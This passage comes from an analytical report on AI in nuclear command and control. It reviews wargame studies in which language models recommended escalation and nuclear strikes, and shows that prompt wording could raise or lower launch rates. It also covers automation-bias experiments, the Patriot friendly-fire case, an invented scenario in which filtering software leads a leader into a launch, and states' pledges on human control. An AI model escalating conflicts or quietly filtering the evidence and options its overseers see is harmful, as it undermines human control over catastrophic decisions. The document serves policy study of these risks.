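The recommendations also varied by country. Averaged over all the models, nuclear threats and strikes made up 31% of the recommendations to North Korea and 10% of those to the United States. This difference may reflect real policies rather than prejudice, since some countries do threaten to use nuclear weapons early in a war, and the models sometimes cited policies such as China's pledge not to use them first. But an analyst who used a model to predict North Korea's next move might get a forecast based on the country's reputation.

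### Can prompts or training reduce escalation?

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran part of Rivera's experiment with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. Instructing the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting lowered the average escalation score by 57%, and reducing the randomness of its answers lowered it by 48%. Giving the model a short summary of research on escalation made little difference.

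The instruction also cut the number of nuclear actions to zero, though there had been only about six across ten simulations without it. The countries still escalated over the 14 days, but less. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. That conclusion seems too strong for one small model and one scenario, but their basic point, that users can easily influence the result, is well supported.

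Prompts can make a model more likely to launch as well as less likely. Claude Sonnet launched in 37% of runs when Touchent told it to reason in Japanese about an English prompt. Telling it to reason in English raised the rate from 40%, with no such instruction, to 93%. Neither instruction mentioned peace or war. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing and culture, from survivors' memories to *Godzilla*, associate nuclear weapons with their victims, but the experiment did not test this explanation. Five of the nine models launched in most runs regardless of the language.

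There is less evidence on how training affects escalation. In Rivera's experiment, the model that escalated most was the only one that had not been trained on human preferences, which companies do to make models more helpful and less harmful. Payne suspects that the same training made GPT-5.2 cautious until it faced a deadline and caution meant certain defeat. That would fit his results, but outsiders can't check it without knowing how OpenAI trained the model. None of these studies trained a model specifically to avoid escalation and then tested it, which Elbaum and Panter list as a next step.

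### From a game to a command post

Payne himself writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. They are more likely to be used for advice, and Cotton, the former head of Strategic Command, wanted AI to help prepare options for a president. So the question is how well these games predict the advice a president or commander would get.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that wargames exist to study human judgement, so games between models reveal something about models but little about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They also expect models to escalate, because so much of the strategic writing that models learn from is about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter others, while officials' private doubts are rarely published.

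Both points are persuasive, but they matter less when judging the model as an adviser. A model that advised a real commander would have learned from the same books. The lack of real stakes may make people more reckless in a game, but a language model has nothing to lose in a real crisis either.

League and Dawson's explanation isn't very reassuring. If models escalate because somebody gives them an objective, military users will give them objectives too, since staff officers plan towards goals that their commanders set. A launch-on-warning decision also comes with a very tight deadline.

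The game's framing is a more serious problem. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. A model in a command post might also refuse, or a military version might have different instructions and training. Lists of options also distort the results. When Jensen's team allowed "none of the above" in a sample of the crisis questions, the models chose it 19% of the time, often to combine options or attach conditions.

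The biggest gap in this research is the lack of a human baseline. Payne calls his rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but neither national leaders nor experts have played his game. Jensen's team also has no human answers for comparison. Lamparth's study is the only one that does, and it included no nuclear options. There is good evidence that language models give unstable advice that depends heavily on how people ask for it, but it is still unknown whether they are more willing than human advisers to recommend using nuclear weapons.

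### What a better experiment would need

League and Dawson propose running one fixed version of a model through one scenario, changing only whether the model has a set goal and whether it chooses from a list. They think a few hundred runs would be enough. The same method could test the effect of Payne's deadline by running one crisis with and without it, and the effect of his scoring by lowering the winner's score for using nuclear weapons.

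Many experts should play the same games, because experts disagree among themselves. They should be randomly assigned to play with or without a model's advice. The study should measure what the people decide, since a bad recommendation does no harm if everyone ignores it. The model should be the version the military would use, with the military's instructions, documents and software.

The scenarios should include false alarms. Payne came close by warning the models in some games that the opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack. In one, Claude began by noting significant gaps in the available intelligence, pulled its forces back and eventually won. In another, Gemini accepted the warning and launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn. But the prompt presented the threat as real and equated hesitation with annihilation, so it was a poor test of whether a model can recognise a false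 alarm. A proper test would mix true and false warnings and count how often the models' advice led people to believe the false ones.

As with false-alarm rates, ruling out rare failures takes many trials. Showing that a model wrongly recommends a launch less than once in 10,000 runs would take about 30,000 runs with no failures. Researchers could easily do that many runs on a computer, but the operators of a warning system have to wait years for their data.

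## Does a person in the loop keep control?

Bad advice from a machine does no damage if the person who receives it rejects it. Most nuclear-armed states rely on this when they say that a human will decide on nuclear use. Experiments suggest that people do reject machine advice, often more readily than critics of military AI expect, but they also reject good advice. And the best-documented accident with an automated weapon happened even though trained operators were at their consoles.

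### Why require a person?

The most practical reason to keep a person in the loop is that people can take account of context that software misses. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of experience with the American Patriot air-defence system, much of it as an Army psychologist. He calls its software "brittle", meaning it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. Operators must handle those, if they have the time and skill. People can also use knowledge that no sensor supplies, as Petrov did when he doubted that a war would start with only five missiles.

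Lin (2025), in the Texas National Security Review article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, adds a moral reason. He thinks that wisdom, compassion and mercy belong in a decision about nuclear weapons. He also thinks that people with no real fear of nuclear war are probably the wrong ones to make that decision, and a computer has no such fear.

Leaving the decision to a person also makes it easier to assign responsibility. A court can try a leader for an unlawful attack, and voters can remove one, but nobody can punish a program. If software launched an attack, its programmers, the commanders who bought it and the leader who switched it on could each claim that somebody else had made the decision. A human decision-maker knows beforehand that the blame will be hard to pass on. This may deter less in nuclear war than elsewhere, because the courts might not survive.

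People are also slow, which can be useful because waiting for their approval gives new data time to arrive and leaders time to change their minds. And a person can refuse an order, whereas software that checks codes will pass on any order that has valid codes.

Specialists who disagree about much else accept these arguments. Jack Shanahan, a retired general writing for the Arms Control Association, wants launch decisions to remain with human leaders. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use more AI to study how crises escalate, but thinks that taking people out of launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. Lin says that no one has seriously proposed giving a computer the final decision, although the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin want looks very much like such a proposal. The main dispute is over how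 much human approval is worth when machines have done most of the work leading up to it.

### What the experiments measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is ignoring a machine that is more reliable than one's own judgement. In a nuclear crisis, automation bias could lead an officer to believe a false warning, and algorithm aversion could lead the same officer to dismiss a machine's correct finding that the warning was false.

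Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile by the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds they played ten more, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the aircraft hidden. In most of these rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and varied at random whether the advice was right.

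Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a moderate amount and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures include people who corrected a mistake, so they measure influence more than bias.

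People who had got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right. A president who has never rehearsed a launch decision may therefore be more easily swayed by AI advice.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) separated good AI advice from bad. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 participants in the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could check the AI's advice against the picture.

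| Easier rounds with AI advice | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 1,592 | 516 |
| Player switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, share of all these rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Player did not switch when the AI was right, share of all these rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow bad advice. They also seemed to weigh advice sensibly, switching their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one and hardly caring whether it was a human or a machine. Training may explain this, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it, because the cadets had volunteered, did much better in the practice rounds and took the test three years after the civilians.

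The last row is less informative than it looks. Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion and conclude that people ignore good advice far more often than they follow bad advice. However, if 702 civilians each played five easy rounds and got AI advice in about 45% of them, there would be roughly 1,580 rounds with advice, almost exactly the number in the table. So the 45% in the last row probably includes many people who were right from the start and had no reason to switch. Similarly, the 18% and 8% probably understate how often bad advice overturns a correct answer, because some players were already wrong.

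Soldiers may trust machines less when lives are at stake. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a replica of a real AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die, and that more detailed information closed the gap. He found no automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* also reports that people in realistic simulations did not always give weight to an AI tool's data.

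These results are good evidence against the claim that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests, but weaker evidence that soldiers catch its mistakes. The Israeli comparison shows whom people trusted, and someone who distrusts a machine in general can still miss a wrong recommendation. More information could also make a bad recommendation more persuasive.

Operators may behave differently in service than they do in studies. According to press reports, Israeli operators approved targets from Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the cause was policy rather than psychological bias, but a person following a policy of quick approval still exercises little judgement.

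None of this directly tests how officers treat advice from a language model, which can explain itself fluently and answer follow-up questions. Public evidence on that is mostly anecdotal. Major General Hank Taylor, the top US Army officer in Korea, said "Chat and I are really close lately" and encouraged subordinates to use a chatbot for personal decisions, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Military Strategy Magazine describes an Army War College experiment in which language models doing staff work had trouble with calculation, geography and long-term memory. Newer models may well do better, but their users would not necessarily be more careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias, or over-reliance on automated systems, when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

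### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. Patriot intercepts missiles and aircraft from the ground. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the launch, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) flying straight at the battery. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes. The software used very broad criteria, based on missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. The aircraft's identification system, which should have answered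 an electronic challenge, had failed without the crew knowing. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the operators knew little about what else was in the air.

They had about a minute to decide, followed their rules and fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on false alarms.

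As a safeguard, commanders then left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire before somebody had taken a second look. Hawley describes how this failed. Interference produced a false missile track, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a ready launcher would fire automatically. One launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead.

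*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, two of which (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, still considered Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because it had engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened its assigned areas. The panel also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. Because real threats were so rare among the many friendly aircraft, Patriot had the same false-alarm problem as a nuclear warning system in peacetime.

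Hawley blames the operators less than the people who prepared them. Earlier tests had shown that the software misclassified targets, but the Army did not fully correct the fault or include it in training. It also gave key positions to inexperienced soldiers and drilled them in routines. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of the Patriot case and three other military accidents, likewise puts much of the blame on how armed forces buy and develop software. An Army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the battalion officer. This complicates the argument from responsibility, since having a person in charge gave the board someone to blame, but a reprimand would have fixed none of the causes.

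The Pentagon required "positive human control" over such weapons at the time. In Hawley's experience, officials thought little more than a "warm body" at the console was enough to meet that requirement. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

A president would have more minutes to decide and more advisers than a Patriot crew. But a president who thinks missiles are about to destroy the country's silos is in much the same position as operators who think a missile is heading for their radar, because both believe they could lose the chance to act if they wait.

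### How control can shrink

Software can reduce a leader's control by selecting the evidence the leader sees. Lin imagines an automated chain that starts with satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader is technically in the loop but can judge the system only by its own output. Advisers add little if they are looking at the same output. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2025) raises the related concern that a human in the loop may be "necessary but insufficient" if technology makes the underlying information unreliable. This can happen without anyone falsifying data, since a filter that discards one odd reading as noise may be working as designed.

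Ranking the options has a similar effect. Leaders rarely invent a military response during a crisis, so they depend on the choices their staff present. Human staffs leave options out too, but a leader can ask another officer, who may disagree. Asking a language model again is a poor substitute, according to an article in War on the Rocks, because every copy of a model has the same biases. The models in Jensen's study sometimes rejected every listed response when allowed to, and a leader might want to do the same.

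Lack of time can make the other two problems impossible to correct. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgement becomes procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them. Kahn and colleagues describe an American unit in which 20 people using an AI targeting system matched the performance of a cell that had needed over 2,000 people in Iraq. Each person then has to oversee about a hundred times as much work. In nuclear command, this pressure would fall mainly on the analysts who screen warnings, because the president has only one decision to make and the missiles' flight time determines the deadline.

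### A launch that everyone approved

Suppose a country with missiles in silos and a few submarines at sea is fighting a conventional war against a nuclear-armed rival. The country's satellites detect large fires at several fuel depots in the rival's territory, and its warning software misclassifies them as missile launches.

A radar that should have detected any missiles by now shows nothing. The software has treated this radar as unreliable since a cyberattack two days earlier, so it ignores the reading and reports a 91% chance of an attack, the same figure as in the earlier example of a single sensor in a crisis. But the radar is working, and it detects 95% of real attacks. Including its reading would have cut the odds of an attack by a factor of about 20, from 10 to 1 in favour to 2 to 1 against, or a 33% chance of an attack. Nobody on the emergency call knows that the radar detected nothing.

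A planning program offers three responses, all of them launches, ranked by how many of the country's silo missiles each would save. The program left out the option of waiting for explosions and then retaliating from submarines, because that option would save no silo missiles and so scored zero.

When the leader joins the call, only four minutes remain to launch the silo missiles. The leader asks whether the warning is certain. An officer runs the assessment again and gets 91%. The leader asks about alternatives and hears about the second and third launch plans. With half a minute left, the leader picks the smallest plan and reads out the code. The missile crews receive a valid order, which contains no evidence for them to question, and turn their keys.

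This launch would satisfy almost any rule that requires only a human decision. The leader asked sensible questions, and nobody was careless or unusually trusting. An officer who could see the raw radar data, or one who mentioned the submarines, might have prevented the launch. Waiting might also have prevented it, because no warheads would have arrived. The crews' power to refuse offered very little protection, since they knew less than anyone else.

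### Is the person the safer part?

People start wars and misread what they see even when no software is involved. CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, describes soldiers who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch for a combatant. It also reports that friendly fire caused 17% of American casualties in major combat in Iraq in 2003. CNA concludes that keeping a human at the trigger will not eliminate such errors, and that making some decisions earlier, at a calmer stage, has worked better.

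Before a crisis begins, leaders can also study their options, rule out targets and settle who must be consulted. But they cannot judge in advance whether a particular warning will be real, so an automatic response prepared in peacetime would commit them too early.

A human sometimes overrides a machine that is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting a correct identification by the ship's combat system. *Machine Failing* treats the case as another example of flawed software development. Both explanations can be true, because a system can hold the right information but present it so badly that a frightened crew does not use it.

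A more basic objection is that requiring a human decision protects the power of whoever makes it. In the United States that is the president alone. An order from a president who was irrational, drunk or mistaken would still satisfy a human-control rule. The Pentagon continuously checks the people who handle nuclear weapons for problems such as alcohol abuse, debt and mental illness, but no such programme covers the president. This is a good reason to require a second person's consent, though that would take time, but a weak argument for automation, because a leader determined to go to war could also switch on an automatic system or change its settings.

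The best counterargument is that well-designed AI could improve human judgement. Lin suggests using it to flag warning signs about people with access to nuclear weapons and to verify their identity before they enter, which would strengthen human control. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* says AI could aid deterrence by improving detection, if governments manage automation bias and other hazards. Even Hawley supports high automation against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators.

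Lin offers six criteria for telling safer uses from riskier ones. He thinks a use makes more sense the more criteria it meets. The table applies them to three cases, drawing partly on his examples.

| Criterion | Predicting equipment failures | Planning targets in peacetime | Advising a leader after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | Usually | No | No |
| Companies already do something similar | Yes | Partly | No |
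| People have time to review the output | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| People can check it against clear facts | Yes | Partly | Not in time |
| The wider system works without it | Yes | Yes | Depends on the design |
| Someone can contain a failure | Yes | Yes, before any launch | Not after a launch |

AI advice during an attack warning does badly by nearly every measure. The same software might be useful a week earlier, when staff could check its work and argue about it. But a tool that reduces mental effort encourages people to hand over their judgement, a problem that Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* also raises. Officers who have relied on a program all week are unlikely to ignore it during an attack warning.

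### When approval is more than a formality

A human decision has value only if the person could reasonably have decided otherwise. For a nuclear launch, this requires some evidence that has not passed through the warning software's filters, and someone who can interpret it. The leader should also hear which data the software rejected. Without this information, a second opinion is likely to repeat the first.

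The list of options has to include waiting, even if the program ranks it last. Staff should be able to tell the leader what the program was set to maximise, because in the invented case that one setting removed the safest choice.

How long leaders have to decide depends more on their country's weapons than on its software. Lin argues that nobody can judge the risks of AI in nuclear command separately from a country's forces and plans. He notes that giving up silo missiles would reduce the danger from false warnings, though he does not say whether the United States should do so. A country that keeps them can still plan to ride out an attack. But if its leaders think they must fire within minutes, better displays will help only a little.

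Training has to include the machine's mistakes. Hawley wants crews to use difficult cases to learn when to trust a system and when to check it. After the Patriot shootdowns, the Defense Science Board recommended exercises with confusing scenarios and surprises. Officers also need to know that they can question a warning or refuse an unlawful order without ruining their careers, and they need enough information to do either sensibly.

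Governments could test much of this by planting false warnings in exercises and counting how many people accept them. If three officers each had an independent 8% chance of accepting a false warning, roughly the cadets' rate, all three would accept it only about once in 2,000 cases. If they all relied on the same screen and deferred to the most senior officer, the chance of all three accepting it could be close to 8%. An exercise would show which figure was more accurate, but only if the person who makes the final decision took part.

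## What have nuclear-armed states promised about human control?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of nuclear weapons or of decisions about them. Israel and North Korea have not. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, which collects these statements, describes a "broad but loose consensus" without agreed definitions. Some statements cover little more than the final decision, while others also cover the warning a leader receives beforehand and the orders crews carry out afterwards, the steps where software is most likely to take over.

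### The American, British and French promise of 2022

Britain was the first nuclear-armed state to make such a promise, in its defence AI strategy of June 2022. The government said it would keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", and urged other nuclear powers to do the same. The promise protects the prime minister's authority but leaves open how much of the work below the prime minister could be handed to software.

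Weeks later, France, the United Kingdom and the United States (2022) made a wider promise in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States*. They submitted the paper to that August's review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper does not mention AI, but in it the three governments undertook to "maintain human control and involvement" in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. They called this long-standing policy, so they evidently did not expect it to change what they were doing.

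In the same list, the three governments also said they had procedures to give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis, a promise that may matter just as much. Britain can keep it fairly easily because its weapons are all on submarines. Keeping it is harder for the United States because, on Blair's schedule, a president would have about seven minutes to choose before the silo missiles were at risk. The American promise is credible only if the president is prepared to let that deadline pass.

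The paper was unlikely to win Russia's support, since it appeared five months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine and condemned Russia's "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric". But all three governments have stood by the promise on human control. The Biden administration repeated it in nearly the same words in its nuclear policy review that October, and France cited it again in its report to the 2026 NPT review conference.

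### A nuclear clause that came and went

In February 2023 the US State Department tried to get other countries to adopt the wording. Its draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy listed about a dozen good practices, including keeping human control and involvement in the same critical actions. The clause would have let a government use a great deal of AI as long as people controlled the critical steps. DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI* overstates the clause by describing it as a call to keep AI out of nuclear employment altogether.

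No other country publicly signed the draft. The State Department then negotiated a new version without the nuclear clause and opened it for endorsement in November 2023. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) reproduces the final text, and none of its ten measures, labelled A to J, concerns nuclear weapons.

*Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, gives the official explanation for the withdrawal, which is that talks with allies had shown the subject needed "much more discussion". *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) says more bluntly that many of the signatories feared they would be legitimising nuclear weapons if they agreed to rules for them.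 The two explanations are compatible, and together they describe an odd outcome, in which the United States withdrew from the text an offer to restrain its own nuclear forces because countries without nuclear weapons were uncomfortable with it.

The remaining measures still have some value. The endorsing states, 58 of them by November 2024, agreed that senior officials should oversee high-consequence systems, that users should learn to resist automation bias, and that operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The measures presumably cover nuclear systems, since an American fact sheet presented them as applying across all military domains, but none of the ten requires a person to approve a launch.

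The nuclear clause reappeared in September 2024 at the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a conference series led by the Netherlands and South Korea. The fifth paragraph of the summit's Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) repeats the 2022 wording almost exactly and adds that it is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". The addition looks like an answer to the objection that Depp describes, and it seems to have worked. More than 60 countries endorsed the Blueprint, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan.

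The Blueprint is weaker than the 2022 statement in one respect. In 2022 the three governments said they "will maintain" human control. The countries that endorsed the Blueprint only invited governments, companies, universities and others to stress how crucial human control is, so, read strictly, none of them promised anything about its own weapons.

China attended the summit but did not endorse the Blueprint. The headline of an AFP report in Fortune, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), is misleading because the Blueprint was non-binding and banned nothing. The nuclear passage is also only part of one of its twenty paragraphs, so China may have objected to something else.

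The next REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, produced a document called Pathways to Action, which does not mention nuclear weapons. It builds on the Seoul Blueprint in general terms and comes closest to the nuclear question in a line stating that AI tools for decision-makers should "support, not replace" human judgement. It also calls for a degree of human involvement "appropriate" to the circumstances. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 endorsers, including Britain, France and Pakistan but not the United States, China, Russia or India.

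An independent commission set up through REAIM had asked for much more, a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states would not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. This is a good explanation for the absence of a treaty but a poor one for dropping a single non-binding sentence that four nuclear-armed states had accepted 17 months earlier, particularly as three of the four also endorsed the new document. RSIS does not identify any government that asked for the sentence to be dropped. The drafters may have left it out because they were writing about how to put principles into practice, and the countries that endorsed the Seoul text have not withdrawn their support.

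### What Washington and Beijing agreed

In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to declare that only humans would control nuclear weapons. China did so on 16 November, when Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met and affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), the national security adviser said that China and the United States had never made this statement before.

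Su and colleagues note that the Chinese foreign ministry published the same commitment in its own account of the meeting, which makes it China's best-attested promise on the subject. But the commitment is only one sentence in each government's summary, and neither government has published a procedure for carrying it out. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests some minimum conditions. Leaders would have to know when AI had produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

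The terms of the November 2026 understanding are much less clear. President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, which the administration now calls "super intelligence" or "SI". No written statement released after the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

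Bessent's own descriptions vary. In *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", which would cover almost everything an army does with AI. He then says that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The difference between "any" and "major" matters for drones but hardly for nuclear weapons, since a nuclear strike is a major military action by any definition.

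A bigger problem is that the leaders spoke of human *control* in 2024, while Bessent spoke of humans being *involved* in 2026. An officer who watches an automatic system and could press a stop button is involved, so having a human on the loop might satisfy the 2026 wording, but it would be harder to call that human control over the decision.

Other accounts of the meeting add little. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Bessent said that the leaders had also discussed nuclear weapons, but he did not link them to AI in his reported remarks. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to work together so that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, 2026, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*), which is a more general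 aim than a rule about military operations. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Until one of them does, the 2026 understanding is best treated as one American official's account of a conversation. The 2024 affirmation is more specific about nuclear weapons, and the Arms Control Association still listed it among both countries' commitments in July 2026. A less publicised agreement from September 2026 may be more useful than either, because a working line of communication would probably help more during a false alarm than another general promise. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments will set up a channel for handling AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications.

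### Two scopes of human control

Nuclear-armed states have made a narrow promise and a wide one about human control. Biden and Xi affirmed the narrow one in 2024. The United States, France and Britain published the wide one in 2022, and the Seoul summit repeated it. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes both, attributing the narrow one to China and the United States and the wide one to France and Britain, although the United States has made both.

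| Wide version (2022) | Narrow version (2024) | What the difference means |
|---|---|---|
| "human control and involvement" | "human control" | A person must take part as well as have authority |
| "all actions critical to" | No equivalent | The promise covers steps around the decision, but each government judges which steps are critical |
| "informing" | No equivalent | Covers warning, intelligence and probably the list of options |
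| "executing" | No equivalent | Covers sending the order, checking it and firing |
| "sovereign decisions" | "the decision" | The plural could include decisions to raise the alert level or to hold back |
| "concerning nuclear weapons employment" | "to use nuclear weapons" | Could include a decision to stop a nuclear war as well as to start one |

Suppose a government replaces the teams that assess missile warnings with a program. The program processes the satellite and radar data, assigns high confidence to an attack by minute 4, and sends this assessment to the president without any analyst having looked at the data. The president considers it for a few minutes and orders a launch.

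The narrow version permits this because a person made the decision. The wide version probably does not, because no human controlled or took part in the assessment. That assessment is the reason the president is on the telephone, so it seems "critical to informing" the decision.

"Probably" is necessary because nobody has defined "critical". A government could claim that the program only supplies one input among several. It could also have an officer at a console approve every assessment within a few seconds, and claim that Hawley's "warm body" met the requirement for involvement. The argument would then be about whether the officer had control. Even so, the wide version gives critics inside and outside the government grounds for complaint that they would not have under the narrow version.

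The two versions also differ in how they apply to a choice made in advance. In the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose, software would authorise a response that the president had chosen in peacetime. Supporters could say that this respects human control over the decision, since the president made it, perhaps after more thought than a crisis would allow, but it would be harder for them to say that a person was involved in executing it.

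Taken literally, the wide version also has a gap. It covers the actions that inform a decision and those that carry it out, but not the decision itself. The three governments surely assumed that a person would decide, but it would be better to say so in a treaty by combining the two versions.

In May 2026, the Trump administration slightly changed the wide version of the promise. Its report for the NPT review conference said a person would stay in the loop "in all cases", both for "informing" presidential decisions to start or end nuclear use and for "executing" them. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of Biden's policy, and it may be no more than that. But the new wording drops Biden's phrase "all actions critical to", which required a person for every critical action. It could mean the same thing, or that one person somewhere in the process of informing the president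 is enough. But it also no longer lets officials exempt a step by calling it uncritical.

### What the other six governments say

Russia prefers to make its own statements. Its report to the 2026 review conference said that human involvement and judgement play a "decisive role" in its handling of nuclear weapons, with strict oversight by the highest political and military leaders. This is broader in scope than the narrow version because it covers the whole "field of nuclear weapons", but it is also vaguer, because human involvement can be decisive without being required at every step.

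If Khalin is right that the modernised Perimeter system can send a launch order without an officer, Russia could still argue that its leaders played the decisive role earlier, when they issued the preliminary command. An automatic launch order would be hard to reconcile with the wide version, which covers execution. Depp wrote in 2024 that Russia "champions" nuclear systems that blur the line of human control, and expected it to resist the American wording for that reason.

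Russia also objects to most of the terms that other countries use. In a comment submitted to the UN in December 2024, it called human control over weapons with AI "an important constraint" but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control", "reliability" or "explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not define them. The objection is partly fair because the terms are vague, but a government that wanted a clear rule could propose its own definitions.

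China has gone a little further in its own documents than in the sentence it agreed with Biden. In a November 2025 white paper on arms control, it said that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". The requirement for human control would rule out a missile that fires without an order, but it is less clear that it covers a machine that persuades a leader to give one. A leader could also take responsibility for a choice that software effectively made. In a 2021 position paper, China said that nobody should use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, and proposed that each country create a mechanism to hold people accountable. Neither paper covers how AI might shape a warning.

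When Depp reviewed the subject in March 2024, India, Pakistan and Israel had made no statement about human control of nuclear weapons. Two of the three have since made one. India's foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in February 2026 that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". This wording is fairly broad, since "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" could include putting missiles on alert or moving warheads, as well as firing.

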